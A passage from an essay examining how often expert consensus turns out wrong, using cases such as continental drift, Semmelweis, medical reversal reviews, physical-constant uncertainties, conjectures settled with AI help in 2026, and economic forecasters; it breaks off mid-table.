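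Trefil concludes that scientists in the 1930s and 1940s were right to reject continental drift, but historians are less sure. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, argues that American geologists rejected it because it clashed with their standards of practice, not because it lacked a mechanism, and that Europeans were receptive much earlier. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes that the papers from the 1926 meeting justified ruling out every form of continental movement. Dutch geologists, who worked in Indonesia, accepted the theory enthusiastically. If geologists in different countries judged much the same evidence so differently, the evidence alone cannot explain why Americans rejected the theory.

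Between 1954 and 1960, researchers used the magnetism of old rocks to test Wegener's idea that continents move, and found support for it. By about 1968 most geologists had accepted its successor, plate tectonics. Trefil stresses that the shift to plate tectonics took less than five years, but the whole dispute had lasted more than fifty. Wegener was right about the movement but wrong about its speed and cause.

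Semmelweis was an insider. According to *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis*, he qualified as a doctor in 1844 and two years later became first assistant, roughly a chief resident, in the maternity department of the Vienna General Hospital. In the clinic where doctors and medical students attended births, women died about three times as often as in the neighbouring clinic run by midwives. Semmelweis decided that the doctors were carrying decaying matter from autopsies on their hands, and in 1847 he made them wash in a chlorine solution. The death rate from childbed fever fell from more than 7 percent a year between 1840 and 1846 to 1.27 percent in 1848.

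*Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) translates an 1849 article that published these figures and a Paris medical journal's editorial reply. The editorial writer objected that the fall in deaths might be a coincidence, since outbreaks of the fever came and went unpredictably. The objection had some basis, because monthly death rates in the doctors' clinic had ranged from under 1 percent to over 22 percent in 1841, and had stayed below 4 percent in the first three months of 1847, before the handwashing began.

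Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) point out in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* that the hospital assigned women to one of two neighbouring clinics by the day they arrived, which comes close to a modern randomised trial. In 1848 the death rates in the two clinics were almost identical, at 1.27 and 1.33 percent. Anyone who compared them had good reason to think that handwashing worked.

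Lynøe and colleagues partly blame the first results, which an ally announced in late 1847. These covered seven months with a death rate of 3.04 percent, including outbreaks that showed Semmelweis that doctors also had to wash between patients. Lynøe and colleagues add that the better figures for 1848 did not appear until his book of 1861, but Kadar and Croft's translation shows that the 1848 rate of 1.27 percent was in print by April 1849. Tulodziecki (2013) offers another explanation in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, arguing that Semmelweis reasoned less well than his admirers believe. Kadar and Croft reject her account.

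Many clinicians adopted Semmelweis's handwashing without accepting his explanation for it. He became a professor in Pest in 1855 and died in an asylum in 1865. *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* dates his vindication to about fifteen years after his death, when doctors adopted the germ theory of disease. His procedure therefore spread much sooner than his theory, which took more than thirty years to be accepted.

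Barry Marshall, who argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, had a much shorter wait. The science writer Matt Ridley groups him with persecuted heretics and suggests that colleagues took him seriously only when he infected himself. Marshall was a trainee physician at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, where his partner, Robin Warren, was a pathologist. In 1984 they reported in the *Lancet* finding curved bacteria in 58 of 100 patients, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers. This did not prove that the bacteria caused the ulcers, because a damaged stomach might be easier to infect. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria that year and developed stomach inflammation but no ulcer, so the question stayed open.

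In 1988 a double-blind trial by Marshall, Warren and their colleagues provided better evidence. Ulcers returned within a year in 84 percent of the patients who were still infected and 21 percent of those whose infection had cleared. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. This was ten years after the *Lancet* paper and six after the trial, which is not especially slow for a change in medical practice. Marshall and Semmelweis also both started from patterns in patients they had examined and ran a trial, rather than reasoning from first principles.

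### How the lists go wrong

Lists of vindicated outsiders suffer from *survivorship bias*, because later generations have more reason to tell the stories of people who succeeded. A student of plate tectonics hears about Wegener but has no reason to learn the other new theories of the Earth that failed. *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists* is a rare collection of failed ideas. It lists scientific beliefs since 1900 that great scientists held, that most of their contemporaries thought badly misguided, and that never caught on.

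The chemist Linus Pauling shows how a failed contrarian can be left out of the record. Ridley quotes him as the eminent scientist who mocked Daniel Shechtman for discovering quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats. Pauling denied that they existed until he died in 1994, two years after crystallographers had widened their definition of a crystal to include them. By then he was the dissenter, and he was wrong, but he appears in the story only as a member of the establishment.

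Surprising claims also spread further than dull ones. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* gives the example of Bryan Caplan, an economist whose book argues that education does little good. Many people know his argument, but hardly anyone reads the academic reviews that find large benefits. One reader replied that this bias can also hide successes, because a contrarian who is right and argues well convinces people, and his view then stops looking contrarian.

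Hindsight bias distorts how readers judge the evidence on each side. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, students read a short account of an early nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, followed by four possible outcomes. Fischhoff didn't tell one group how the conflict had ended. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so three of them received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

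| Outcome | Average estimate without being told | Average estimate when told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| **British victory** | 34% | 57% |
| **Gurkha victory** | 21% | 38% |
| **Stalemate, no peace settlement** | 32% | 48% |
| **Stalemate, peace settlement** | 12% | 27% |

Students rated each outcome 15 to 23 points more likely if they believed it had happened. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or to guess what others without that knowledge had answered. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. A reader who knows that continents move will therefore tend to overrate the evidence Wegener had in 1926 and judge his critics too harshly. Any fair test on past disputes has to hide the outcomes from the people who weigh the arguments.

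Some lists present insiders as outsiders. Quartz introduces twenty rejected ideas by describing the typical discoverer as often young, outside the dominant institutions and without impressive credentials. But Semmelweis, Alfvén and Shechtman were all professionals in the subjects they changed. Their victories, like any win for Sumner over his fellow economists, count in favour of dissenting experts, not untrained critics.

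Outsiders also tend to get too much credit in hindsight. Beatty's list credits Chandrasekhar with originating the theory of black holes, but Eddington had attacked a narrower result, the maximum mass of a white dwarf (the dense remnant of a star). Slate Star Codex illustrates a cruder version with an imaginary book by the conspiracy theorist David Icke, which claims that the Queen is a lizard and that her family descends from German nobles. A century later, readers forget the lizard and praise Icke for discovering her ancestry, which was already common knowledge. Someone who makes enough claims, or makes them vaguely enough, can nearly always point to one that seems right. The same applies to a forecaster who becomes famous for predicting one crash.

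### What fifty victories can hide

Even an accurate list of vindicated outsiders would not show whether experts or outsiders fail more often. In a hypothetical field, experts accept 10,000 claims, and 200 of them are wrong. Outsiders challenge 1,000 of these claims, and 50 of the challenged claims are wrong.

| | Claim wrong | Claim right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenged** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
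| **Not challenged** | 150 | 8,850 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

People remember the outsiders' 50 victories, which are enough to fill several popular lists, but the outsiders were wrong in the other 950 of the 1,000 disputes. Still, 5 percent of the claims they challenged were wrong, compared with 2 percent of all claims, so a challenged claim was 2.5 times as likely to be wrong as an average one. If the outsiders had picked 1,000 claims at random, about 20 would have been wrong.

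On these figures, someone who knows only that a claim has been challenged should raise the chance that the experts are wrong from 2 percent to 5 percent, and should still believe the experts. A research funder with a cheap and decisive test might reasonably take the challenges more seriously, because testing challenged claims would find one error for every 20 tests, compared with one for every 50 if claims were tested at random.

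The list of 50 winners is not enough to show how often outsiders win without the number of claims they challenged. The list would be just as long whether they had challenged 60 claims or 5,000, but they would have won 83 percent of their disputes in the first case and 1 percent in the second, which is worse than picking targets at random.

### Counting the losers

A few institutions have kept records of failed challenges. In 1908 the Göttingen academy of sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks, left by Paul Wolfskehl, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The academy registered 621 attempts in the first year. Nobody kept a full count after that, but the correspondence grew to about three metres of paper, and in the 1970s three or four attempts still arrived each month. Andrew Wiles,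 a number theorist at Princeton, won the prize in 1997.

The amateurs therefore had no successes in at least 621 attempts, and probably in thousands. Most mathematicians already believed the theorem, so the dispute was over whether the entrant's argument proved it, and the money attracted people who would not otherwise have tried. But unlike with most such records, anyone with the training can check the outsiders' proofs for errors.

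Gerhard Woeginger, a computer scientist, kept a list of claimed solutions to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. The list has 116 entries from 1986 to 2016, of which 61 are claims that P equals NP, 49 are claims that it does not, and 6 are other claims, such as that the question is undecidable. Specialists have accepted none of them. Even a sceptic who distrusts the specialists can see that at least 49 of the claims are false, because P cannot both equal NP and differ from it.

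The 61 claims that P equals NP challenge consensus more clearly, since 88 percent of respondents to a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch believed the opposite. The 49 claims that P does not equal NP matched the majority view and failed only as proofs. Some entries also came from trained researchers. Vinay Deolalikar of Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, for example, made an attempt in 2010, and specialists found serious flaws in it within days. The list therefore reflects the difficulty of the problem as well as the poor record of outsiders.

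In medicine, patients' results can settle a dispute regardless of what doctors think. The United States government has funded trials of alternative therapies, many through a centre within the National Institutes of Health. The Associated Press reported in 2009 that ten years of this research had cost $2.5 billion and that almost none of the remedies had worked. Ginger for nausea after chemotherapy was a possible exception, and acupuncture and yoga showed signs of relieving some symptoms.

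One of the larger trials gave either the herbal extract ginkgo or a placebo to more than 3,000 people, most of them aged 75 or older, and followed them for about six years. Each year, 3.3 percent of the ginkgo group developed dementia, compared with 2.9 percent of the placebo group. Another trial tested the supplements glucosamine and chondroitin on 1,583 people with arthritis of the knee. Neither worked better than a placebo overall. Taking both appeared to help a small group with worse pain, but a result in one subgroup can easily arise by chance.

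The Associated Press figure is a sum of money, so it doesn't give an exact success rate. Trials can also miss small benefits. Conventional treatments fail trials too, so the comparison needs a figure for them. People without training have little basis for judging remedies or mathematical proofs. A critic of a central bank, who can draw on an ongoing dispute among economists, may do much better than an amateur number theorist.

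### Errors nobody has found yet

Lists of vindicated outsiders make outsiders look more reliable than they are. A count of both successes and failures on any given date has the opposite bias, because some of the people it counts as failures will later prove right. A count made in 1952 would have included Wegener among the failures. At the time, scientists remembered him mainly for a theory of how ice crystals grow in clouds and for leading an expedition to Greenland.

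Suppose that historians of the invented field have recognised only 30 of the 50 correct challenges, and that nobody has found any other errors. The outsiders' recorded success rate is then 3 percent instead of 5, and the experts' recorded error rate is 0.3 percent instead of 2. The missing errors distort the experts' rate more, in their favour, because they include the 150 wrong claims that no outsider challenged.

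Alexander's estimate of ten years to acceptance has the same weakness, since it includes only ideas that won acceptance. A wrong consensus that lasts for a century cannot raise the average until it is overturned. He recognised a related problem in his own defence of scientific consensus. He could excuse a past error because scientists had corrected it, treat a live dispute as the start of a correction, and dismiss a lone dissenter as a crackpot. If the dissenter later won acceptance, he could count that as another correction. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers would have to draw accepted claims at random and retest them, whether or not anyone had challenged them.

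## How often accepted claims are later overturned

Nobody has drawn accepted claims at random from the whole of science and retested them. Philosophers and doctors have tried partial versions, and the failure rates they report range from zero to six in seven. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted.

### Laudan's dead theories

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that had worked well in their day but that scientists now reject. They included the theories of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off; caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat; and the ether, a medium that supposedly filled space and carried light. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose basic entities we still believe in, there were half a dozen successful ones whose entities we do not. Many philosophers have concluded from this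 kind of record that most of today's successful theories are probably false, since most successful theories of the past were. They call this argument the *pessimistic induction*.

This argument predates Laudan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Tolstoy argued in 1893 that later generations would view some of the science of his day the way his own generation viewed medieval scholasticism. The physiologist Charles Richet replied in 1895 with examples that pointed the other way. In one, two scientists had said in 1823 that almost certainly nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later researchers had isolated and analysed haemoglobin. Both sides could choose examples that supported their view.

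Laudan's ratio implies a failure rate of about 86 percent, but he introduced it with "I daresay" and gave no count to support it. It isn't clear how to count theories, because people disagree about where one ends and another begins. Even copies of his list differ. *Historical Inductions*, by the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, prints twelve entries, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints thirteen because it includes a separate ether meant to explain gravity.

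The larger problem is that Laudan chose his theories because they had failed. His list leaves out the theories that survived, just as lists of vindicated outsiders leave out those who turned out to be wrong. He may not have meant it as a sample. On one reading, he wanted only to refute the claim that a theory's success shows it to be true, and a few counterexamples would be enough for that. Mizrahi replies that a few exceptions cannot refute defenders of science, who claim only that successful theories tend to be roughly true.

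We could not infer the present failure rate even from an accurate past one. In *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, Ruhmkorff compares scientists to Hercule Poirot. When Poirot clears his first five suspects, he becomes more suspicious of those who are left, rather than concluding that nobody committed the murder. Competing theories of the same phenomenon also exclude one another, so refuting some of them can make the rest more likely. But a long run of refutations might mean that nobody has yet thought of the true theory.

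Ruhmkorff uses an urn to show how these two effects combine. It starts with 100 balls, of which 99 are white and stand for false theories. The red one stands for the true theory, but there is a probability *p* that it leaked out before anyone began drawing. After *i* draws, all of them white, the probability that the red ball was never there to find is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(100 − *i*)/100)

He works this out for *p* = 10 percent. The last column gives the same calculation for a leak a hundred times less likely.

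| White balls drawn | Red ball missing, if *p* = 10% | Red ball missing, if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 11% | 0.1% |
| **50** | 18% | 0.2% |
| **90** | 53% | 1% |
| **99** | 92% | 9% |

Suppose 99 of 100 candidate theories have failed. Two observers who know this history, and differ only in how likely they first thought it was that the true theory was among the candidates, can reach opposite conclusions about the last one. One should be almost sure it is false, and the other should be fairly confident it is true. The model is rough, because real scientists never have a full list of candidates, but it shows why the number of rejected theories cannot settle how many current ones are wrong.

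### Drawing theories at random

Mizrahi tried to replace hand-picked lists with random samples. For *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, he searched a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", then drew 40 of the 1,046 resulting entries at random.

| Mizrahi's verdict | Number | Examples |
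|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 32 | electrons, enzymes, isotopes |
| **Abandoned** | 3 | ether, absolute space, epigenesis |
| **Debated** | 5 | superstrings, preons, the multiverse, supermembranes, jumping genes |

In his earlier sample of 40 uses of the word "theory", 72 percent were accepted, 15 percent abandoned and 12 percent debated. In the newer sample, only 7.5 percent are abandoned, but the sample is so small that the true share for all the entries could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percent.

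Some of the verdicts look wrong. Biologists have accepted jumping genes, pieces of DNA that move around the genome, for decades. Epigenesis, the view that an embryo forms its parts gradually instead of growing from a complete miniature, won its dispute in outline. Correcting both would slightly improve science's record. But many of the accepted entries, such as "ion pair" and "wave packet", are terms a student needs to look up, and hardly anyone would call them theories that might have failed.

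The source of the sample matters more than any of these verdicts. The editors of a current reference work have little reason to include a forgotten mistake. Suppose that scientists accepted 1,000 claims in 1900 and have since rejected 400 of them. A modern dictionary might cover 540 of the 600 claims they still accept and 40 of the 400 they rejected. A random sample of its entries would then suggest a failure rate of about 7 percent (40 out of 580) instead of the real 40 percent. Mizrahi points out that his sources describe discarded ideas and that the historical companion goes back to the Renaissance, which reduces the bias by an unknown amount. To remove it, he would have had to sample a reference work published in 1900 and check which of its claims scientists still accept.

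His other tests have the same weakness. He searched journal articles published since the early 1980s for the word "posit" and its variants, and took 50 results each from the life sciences and physics. He found 32 current posits in the life sciences and 42 in physics, and compared these with the twelve on Laudan's list. But recent articles tend to discuss current ideas, and the length of Laudan's list depended on where Laudan chose to end it. In the physics results, he also counted the multiverse as a current posit, although he classed it as debated in his reference-book sample.

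The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach argued against the pessimistic induction using figures on the growth of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he estimated that the number of scientific papers has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries, so Laudan's examples come from roughly the first 5 percent of all scientific work. Fahrbach thought a pessimist would struggle to find even one or two equally successful theories that scientists had accepted in the last 50 to 80 years and then abandoned.

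Brad Wray replied that someone could have made the same argument in 1950 about the theories of the previous sixty years, or in 1890 about those before that, and would have been wrong both times. The encyclopedia answers that Wray treats science as equally far from the truth in every period, though general relativity has far better evidence than Aristotle's crystalline spheres had. Florian Müller instead objected that basic results take less work to establish than later refinements, so a doubling of papers may bring much less than a doubling of knowledge.

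The recent theories Fahrbach cites have also had less time to fail. Their clean record is some evidence that they are better than older theories, but it would be stronger evidence if they had been tested for a century.

### A test that no failed claim has passed

In 2013 Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, published a list of twenty successful theories that were wrong or at least troublesome for defenders of science. He has since argued that people can identify claims that will last as long as science does without weighing the evidence themselves. *What is future-proof science?* (Vickers, 2022) sets two conditions for such claims. At least 95 percent of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse. Vickers says nobody has ever overturned a claim that met both conditions.

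His best evidence comes from claims that scientists could later observe directly. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, he describes how geologists agreed that continents move before satellites could measure the movement. Chemists agreed on the ring shape of the benzene molecule, and biologists on the double helix of DNA, before microscopes could show either. In every such case, he says, a solid consensus proved right.

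Nineteenth-century physics is the obvious counterexample. In 1903 Albert Michelson wrote that the chance of anyone ever replacing the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote", shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics transformed the subject. Vickers excludes this case because physicists then were a small, undiverse group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. Critics questioned the diversity condition. David Harker suggested that the geologists who once rejected continental drift could easily have been more diverse, and their false claim might then have passed the test. Nicola Mößner asked how diverse a community must be.

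In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers replies that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary. He says that claims from very diverse communities are safe, not that claims from less diverse ones are false, so he can set the bar as high as he likes without giving an exact threshold. He grants that someone could raise Harker's worry about physics too, but he suspects that a more diverse group of physicists would have been more cautious, and cites research on overconfidence in men and women. One of those studies is about stock market investors, so it only weakly supports his suspicion about Victorian physicists.

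A strict standard protects the rule from counterexamples but also reduces the evidence for it. If the physicists of 1900 were too uniform to count, so were most scientific communities before the later twentieth century. The "entire history of science" is then mostly a few recent decades, and claims that recent, like Fahrbach's theories, have had little time to fail.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín worried that the argument is circular, because we need to know which claims are safe to judge how much diversity is enough, and we need the diversity condition to judge which claims are safe. Vickers answers that we can check some claims in other ways. For example, satellites measure the movement of continents regardless of what geologists think, so such cases can show what kind of community to trust.

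Vickers also doesn't count all the claims that have met his test. He lists thirty examples of established facts, such as that smoking causes cancer. If thirty claims chosen at random from those that met the test had all held up, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. With 300 claims the upper limit would be about 1 percent, and with 3,000 about 0.1 percent. For most past claims, nobody asked enough scientists to know whether 95 percent agreed. Vickers accepts that this is hard to establish even today, and wants a permanent institute to survey scientists.

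How often claims are overturned also depends on how they are worded. Vickers recommends phrasing facts so that they survive later corrections. "Smoking causes cancer" will stand even if biologists change their account of how it does so. That is sensible, but any field's failure rate will fall if it states its beliefs less precisely. Wegener's general claim that continents move was right, for instance, but his more precise claim about how fast they move was wrong.

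### When doctors test what they already do

Ruhmkorff thinks that if a pessimistic argument can work at all, it will work for one field at a time, and he uses medicine as his example. Medicine suits this purpose because researchers can test a treatment on patients regardless of what doctors believe about it, and several teams have counted the results.

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read every original article published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 981 tested something new and 363 tested something doctors already did. In 146 of those 363 (40 percent), the established practice was no better than a lesser treatment, which they called a reversal. It was better in 138 (38 percent), and the other 79 were inconclusive.

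*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to the *Lancet* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* for 2003 to 2017, and to later years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It found 396 reversals. The summary gives this as 13 percent of all 3,017 randomised trials, but 1,373 of those tested new practices, which could not be reversed. Reversals made up 24 percent of the 1,644 trials of established practices. The review did not separate positive from inconclusive results in the other trials of established practices, so the share upheld is unknown, but it is at most about three-quarters.

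*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021), a later review of three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found 64 reversals. These made up 4 percent of all trials and 13 percent of those that tested established practices.

| Review | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prasad and colleagues**, one general journal | 363 | 146 | 40% |
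| **Herrera-Perez and colleagues**, three general journals | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| **Haslam and colleagues**, three cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The reviews share some methods and personnel, but the two later ones were stricter. They counted only randomised trials and looked for a systematic review (a study that pools all the trials on a question) to check each apparent reversal. In the 2019 review, these studies confirmed 209 reversals and refuted 19 others, which the reviewers dropped. For the rest, the pooled evidence was unclear or missing. Counting only confirmed reversals lowers the share from 24 to about 13 percent.

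These failure rates cover only practices that somebody thought worth testing. Ethics committees generally allow randomized trials only when there is real doubt about which option is better, so nobody runs a trial of insulin against no insulin for type 1 diabetes. One of the reversed practices was surgery for a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, in patients who also had arthritis. Surgeons in the United States were performing more than 465,000 operations of this type a year, and researchers tested the surgery because there was little solid evidence that it helped. After six months, patients who had surgery could move about no better than those who had physical therapy.

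The effect of this selection could be large. Suppose that trials have tested a tenth of all established practices and overturned 24 percent of those. If trials of the remaining practices would overturn them half as often, the overall rate is about 13 percent, and if a tenth as often, it is under 5 percent. Journal editors may add to the effect, because a trial that overturns a common treatment makes a better article than one that confirms it.

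Trials can also fail to show a benefit from treatments that work. If 80 of 100 practices are effective and trials detect a real benefit nine times out of ten, the trials will miss the benefit of 8 effective practices. They will also correctly find no benefit for nearly all of the 20 ineffective ones, so there will be about 28 apparent reversals, 8 of them mistaken.

Breast cancer screening for women in their forties may have been wrongly counted as a reversal. The 2019 review classified it as one because, under its rules, a trial of 160,921 women had failed to show a benefit. Women offered annual screening had 17 percent fewer deaths from breast cancer over about eleven years, but the result was also compatible with anything from 34 percent fewer deaths to 4 percent more. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, recommended mammograms every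 two years from the age of 40.

Not every practice in these reviews represents an expert consensus. The reviewers called a practice established if a guideline endorsed it or if they could document its use outside trials, even when only some doctors used it. One review counts thigh-length compression stockings, which national stroke guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots. A trial of about 2,500 patients found that the stockings did not prevent clots and caused more complications. But the review also counts vitamin A for newborns in Africa, although the World Health Organization had said there was too little evidence to recommend it.

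Counting changes in official guidelines avoids this problem. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 129 guidelines from 1990 to 2019 that had gone through at least two editions. In 10 of them (8 percent), the issuing society withdrew earlier advice and recommended against the practice without offering a replacement. Each guideline contains many recommendations, so the rate per recommendation must be much lower. This method instead undercounts bad advice, since it misses any that a society has not yet noticed or has quietly replaced.

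Treatments adopted in haste are probably overturned more often. Haslam and Prasad (2024) examined the US National Institutes of Health's Covid-19 treatment recommendations and reported that large trials had contradicted many of the practices doctors adopted early in the pandemic. Errors last longer in ordinary times. The cancer treatments in the 2021 review had been in use for a median of at least nine years before the trial that overturned them, and one had been in use for fifty.

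### Who did the overturning

None of the three reviews recorded the professions of the people who ran the trials. But assigning thousands of patients to treatments takes hospitals, doctors and statisticians, and these trials appeared in the profession's leading journals. *The reversal of cardiology practices* credits investigators willing to challenge long-standing dogma, and notes that only 11 percent of the recommendations in the guidelines of two American heart associations rested on the highest grade of evidence. The field had therefore already graded many of the overturned beliefs as weak.

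Funding mattered as well as expertise. Non-industry sources such as public bodies and charities were the sole funders of 64 percent of the reversal trials in the 2019 review, while companies were the sole funders of 9 percent. In the cancer journals, companies helped to fund 41 percent of the reversal trials, compared with 78 percent of cancer trials in general. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that incentives predict where errors survive, since a company gains little from proving that a treatment it already sells is useless. However, companies also fund many trials of new drugs, which by definition cannot be reversals, so part of the gap would exist even without that incentive.

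Someone who had rejected every established practice in these reviews would have been right in about half of the decided cases in the first review and no more than a quarter of all cases in the second. Those rates depend on doctors having chosen which practices to test. A critic who rejected medical practices indiscriminately would have been right less often.

### Error bars that were too short

Physicists publish uncertainties with their measurements, so later researchers can check their confidence as well as their answers. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later, more precise ones, and found that the published uncertainties were consistently too small.

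New evidence can make an accepted value less accurate, as happened with the speed of light. In 1929 the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. In 1941, with newer measurements, he recommended 299,776, again give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, so his 1929 figure was within its stated margin, while his 1941 figure was off by more than four times its margin.

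The usual cause is a *systematic error*, a fault in the method or equipment that pushes every reading the same way. Repeating the measurement makes the readings agree more closely but doesn't bring them nearer to the truth. Researchers have to estimate how large such faults might be, and like the Covid forecasters of March 2020, they tend to guess too low. Physicists may also stop looking for faults once their results agree with an accepted value.

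In 1986, the international committee that recommends values for physical constants gave the strength of gravity with an uncertainty of 0.013 percent. A German laboratory later obtained a result about 0.6 percent higher, and in 1998 the committee widened the uncertainty to 0.15 percent. Other laboratories did not reproduce the German result, and the committee has since narrowed the range again. By the committee's recent figures, the 1986 value was off by about twice its stated uncertainty, a mild miss. The value was roughly right, but for twelve years the committee claimed more precision than it could justify.

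In *Not Normal* (2017), the physicist David Bailey compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. If stated uncertainties were accurate and errors followed the usual bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty less than once in a million comparisons. In some of his data, such gaps were up to 100,000 times more common than that. Medical researchers judged their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

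An outsider could use this record without knowing any physics. He could take the experts' value as his best estimate and widen their range, because such ranges have tended to be too narrow. He would be better calibrated than the experts while agreeing with them on the value. He would have no reason to prefer a value he had worked out himself.

### Conjectures settled in 2026

Mathematicians hold many beliefs they have not proved, and a proof eventually shows whether they were right. Several of these beliefs were tested in 2026, when artificial intelligence systems began to solve problems that had been open for decades.

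The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Most specialists believed the hypothesis, partly because computers had checked the first ten trillion zeros without finding an exception. But J. E. Littlewood, one of the leading number theorists of the twentieth century, thought it false, and Aleksandar Ivić published a paper setting out reasons for doubt. In November 2026 mathematicians proved it with the help of AI, so the majority were right.

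Checking many cases can mislead. The Mertens conjecture, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, also held in every case anyone had calculated, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

Specialists widely believed that the fastest possible method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n* log *n* steps. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured this limit in 1971, when they found a method much faster than the school one, which takes about *n*² steps. For two 1,000-digit numbers, the school method takes about a million steps, and the conjectured limit is around 10,000. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that reached the limit in 2019. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer steps, as Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*.

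The specialists had been wrong about the limit, although the improvement was tiny. Their evidence was weaker than that for the Riemann hypothesis, because they had nothing comparable to the ten trillion checked zeros. They relied mainly on the fact that clever people had failed to do better, but those people had mostly tried similar methods, so their failures were not independent.

Another problem settled that year does not count for or against consensus, because specialists had not agreed on the answer beforehand. The invariant subspace problem asks whether certain operations on infinite-dimensional spaces always map some smaller part of the space into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample found by its model Claude. Per Enflo, who had earlier found a counterexample for a wider class of spaces, had posted an argument in 2023 that the answer was yes for the narrower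 class at issue here.

These results provide little evidence about outsiders, because the AI systems had learned from mathematicians' published work and the companies that ran them employ researchers with mathematical training. The results also do not give a failure rate, because the problems that AI solved first may be unusual. Estimating a rate would require listing open conjectures in advance and asking specialists how confident they were in each.

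William Gasarch's polls found that 61 percent of respondents in 2002, 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019 believed that P does not equal NP. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to *Quanta Magazine*. There seems to be no comparable poll for the Riemann hypothesis or for multiplication, so it is impossible to tell whether specialists were 99 percent or only 70 percent sure of the belief that failed.

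## What happens to people who depart from the consensus

A famous correct dissent is weak evidence of the dissenter's judgment unless we also know how often that person dissented and was wrong. Lists of vindicated outsiders omit the wrong dissents, but some researchers have used records that include them. Most people in these records are professionals, and many are experts in the subject they were judging, so the records are better evidence about contrarian experts and trained newcomers than about untrained outsiders.

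### Forecasters who foresaw a surprise

The *Wall Street Journal* asks professional economists to forecast interest rates and inflation, and publishes each forecast under the economist's name. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used these forecasts to test whether people who foresee unusual events are good forecasters in general. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast.

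The economists who were best at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. One of them correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but was also the least accurate forecaster in the group, missing the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others, according to Denrell (2013) in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with the *Harvard Business Review*.

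Denrell illustrates a lucky call with Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the most accurate in the last round of the data. Sohn, one of the few who had expected high inflation, credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans, which suggested to him that people had money to spend. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

A correct call could be a bad sign about a forecaster because some forecasters overreact to weak evidence and so make more extreme calls, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers.

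Suppose economic growth typically differs from the average forecast by one percentage point, and a boom is growth at least two points above that forecast. If the differences follow a bell curve, there will be about 23 booms in 1,000 forecasts. Each forecaster also receives a private tip, like Sohn's visit to the jeans maker. The tip equals the true difference plus an error, which is typically 1.7 points, so the error's variance is three times that of growth. The best forecast therefore moves 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, of the way from the average forecast to the tip. If the tip points to growth four points above the average forecast, a careful forecaster will predict one point above it, while a forecaster who overreacts by taking the tip at face value will predict four points above it.

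| Forecaster | Share of the tip believed | Booms predicted | Predicted booms that happened | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeats the average forecast** | none | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
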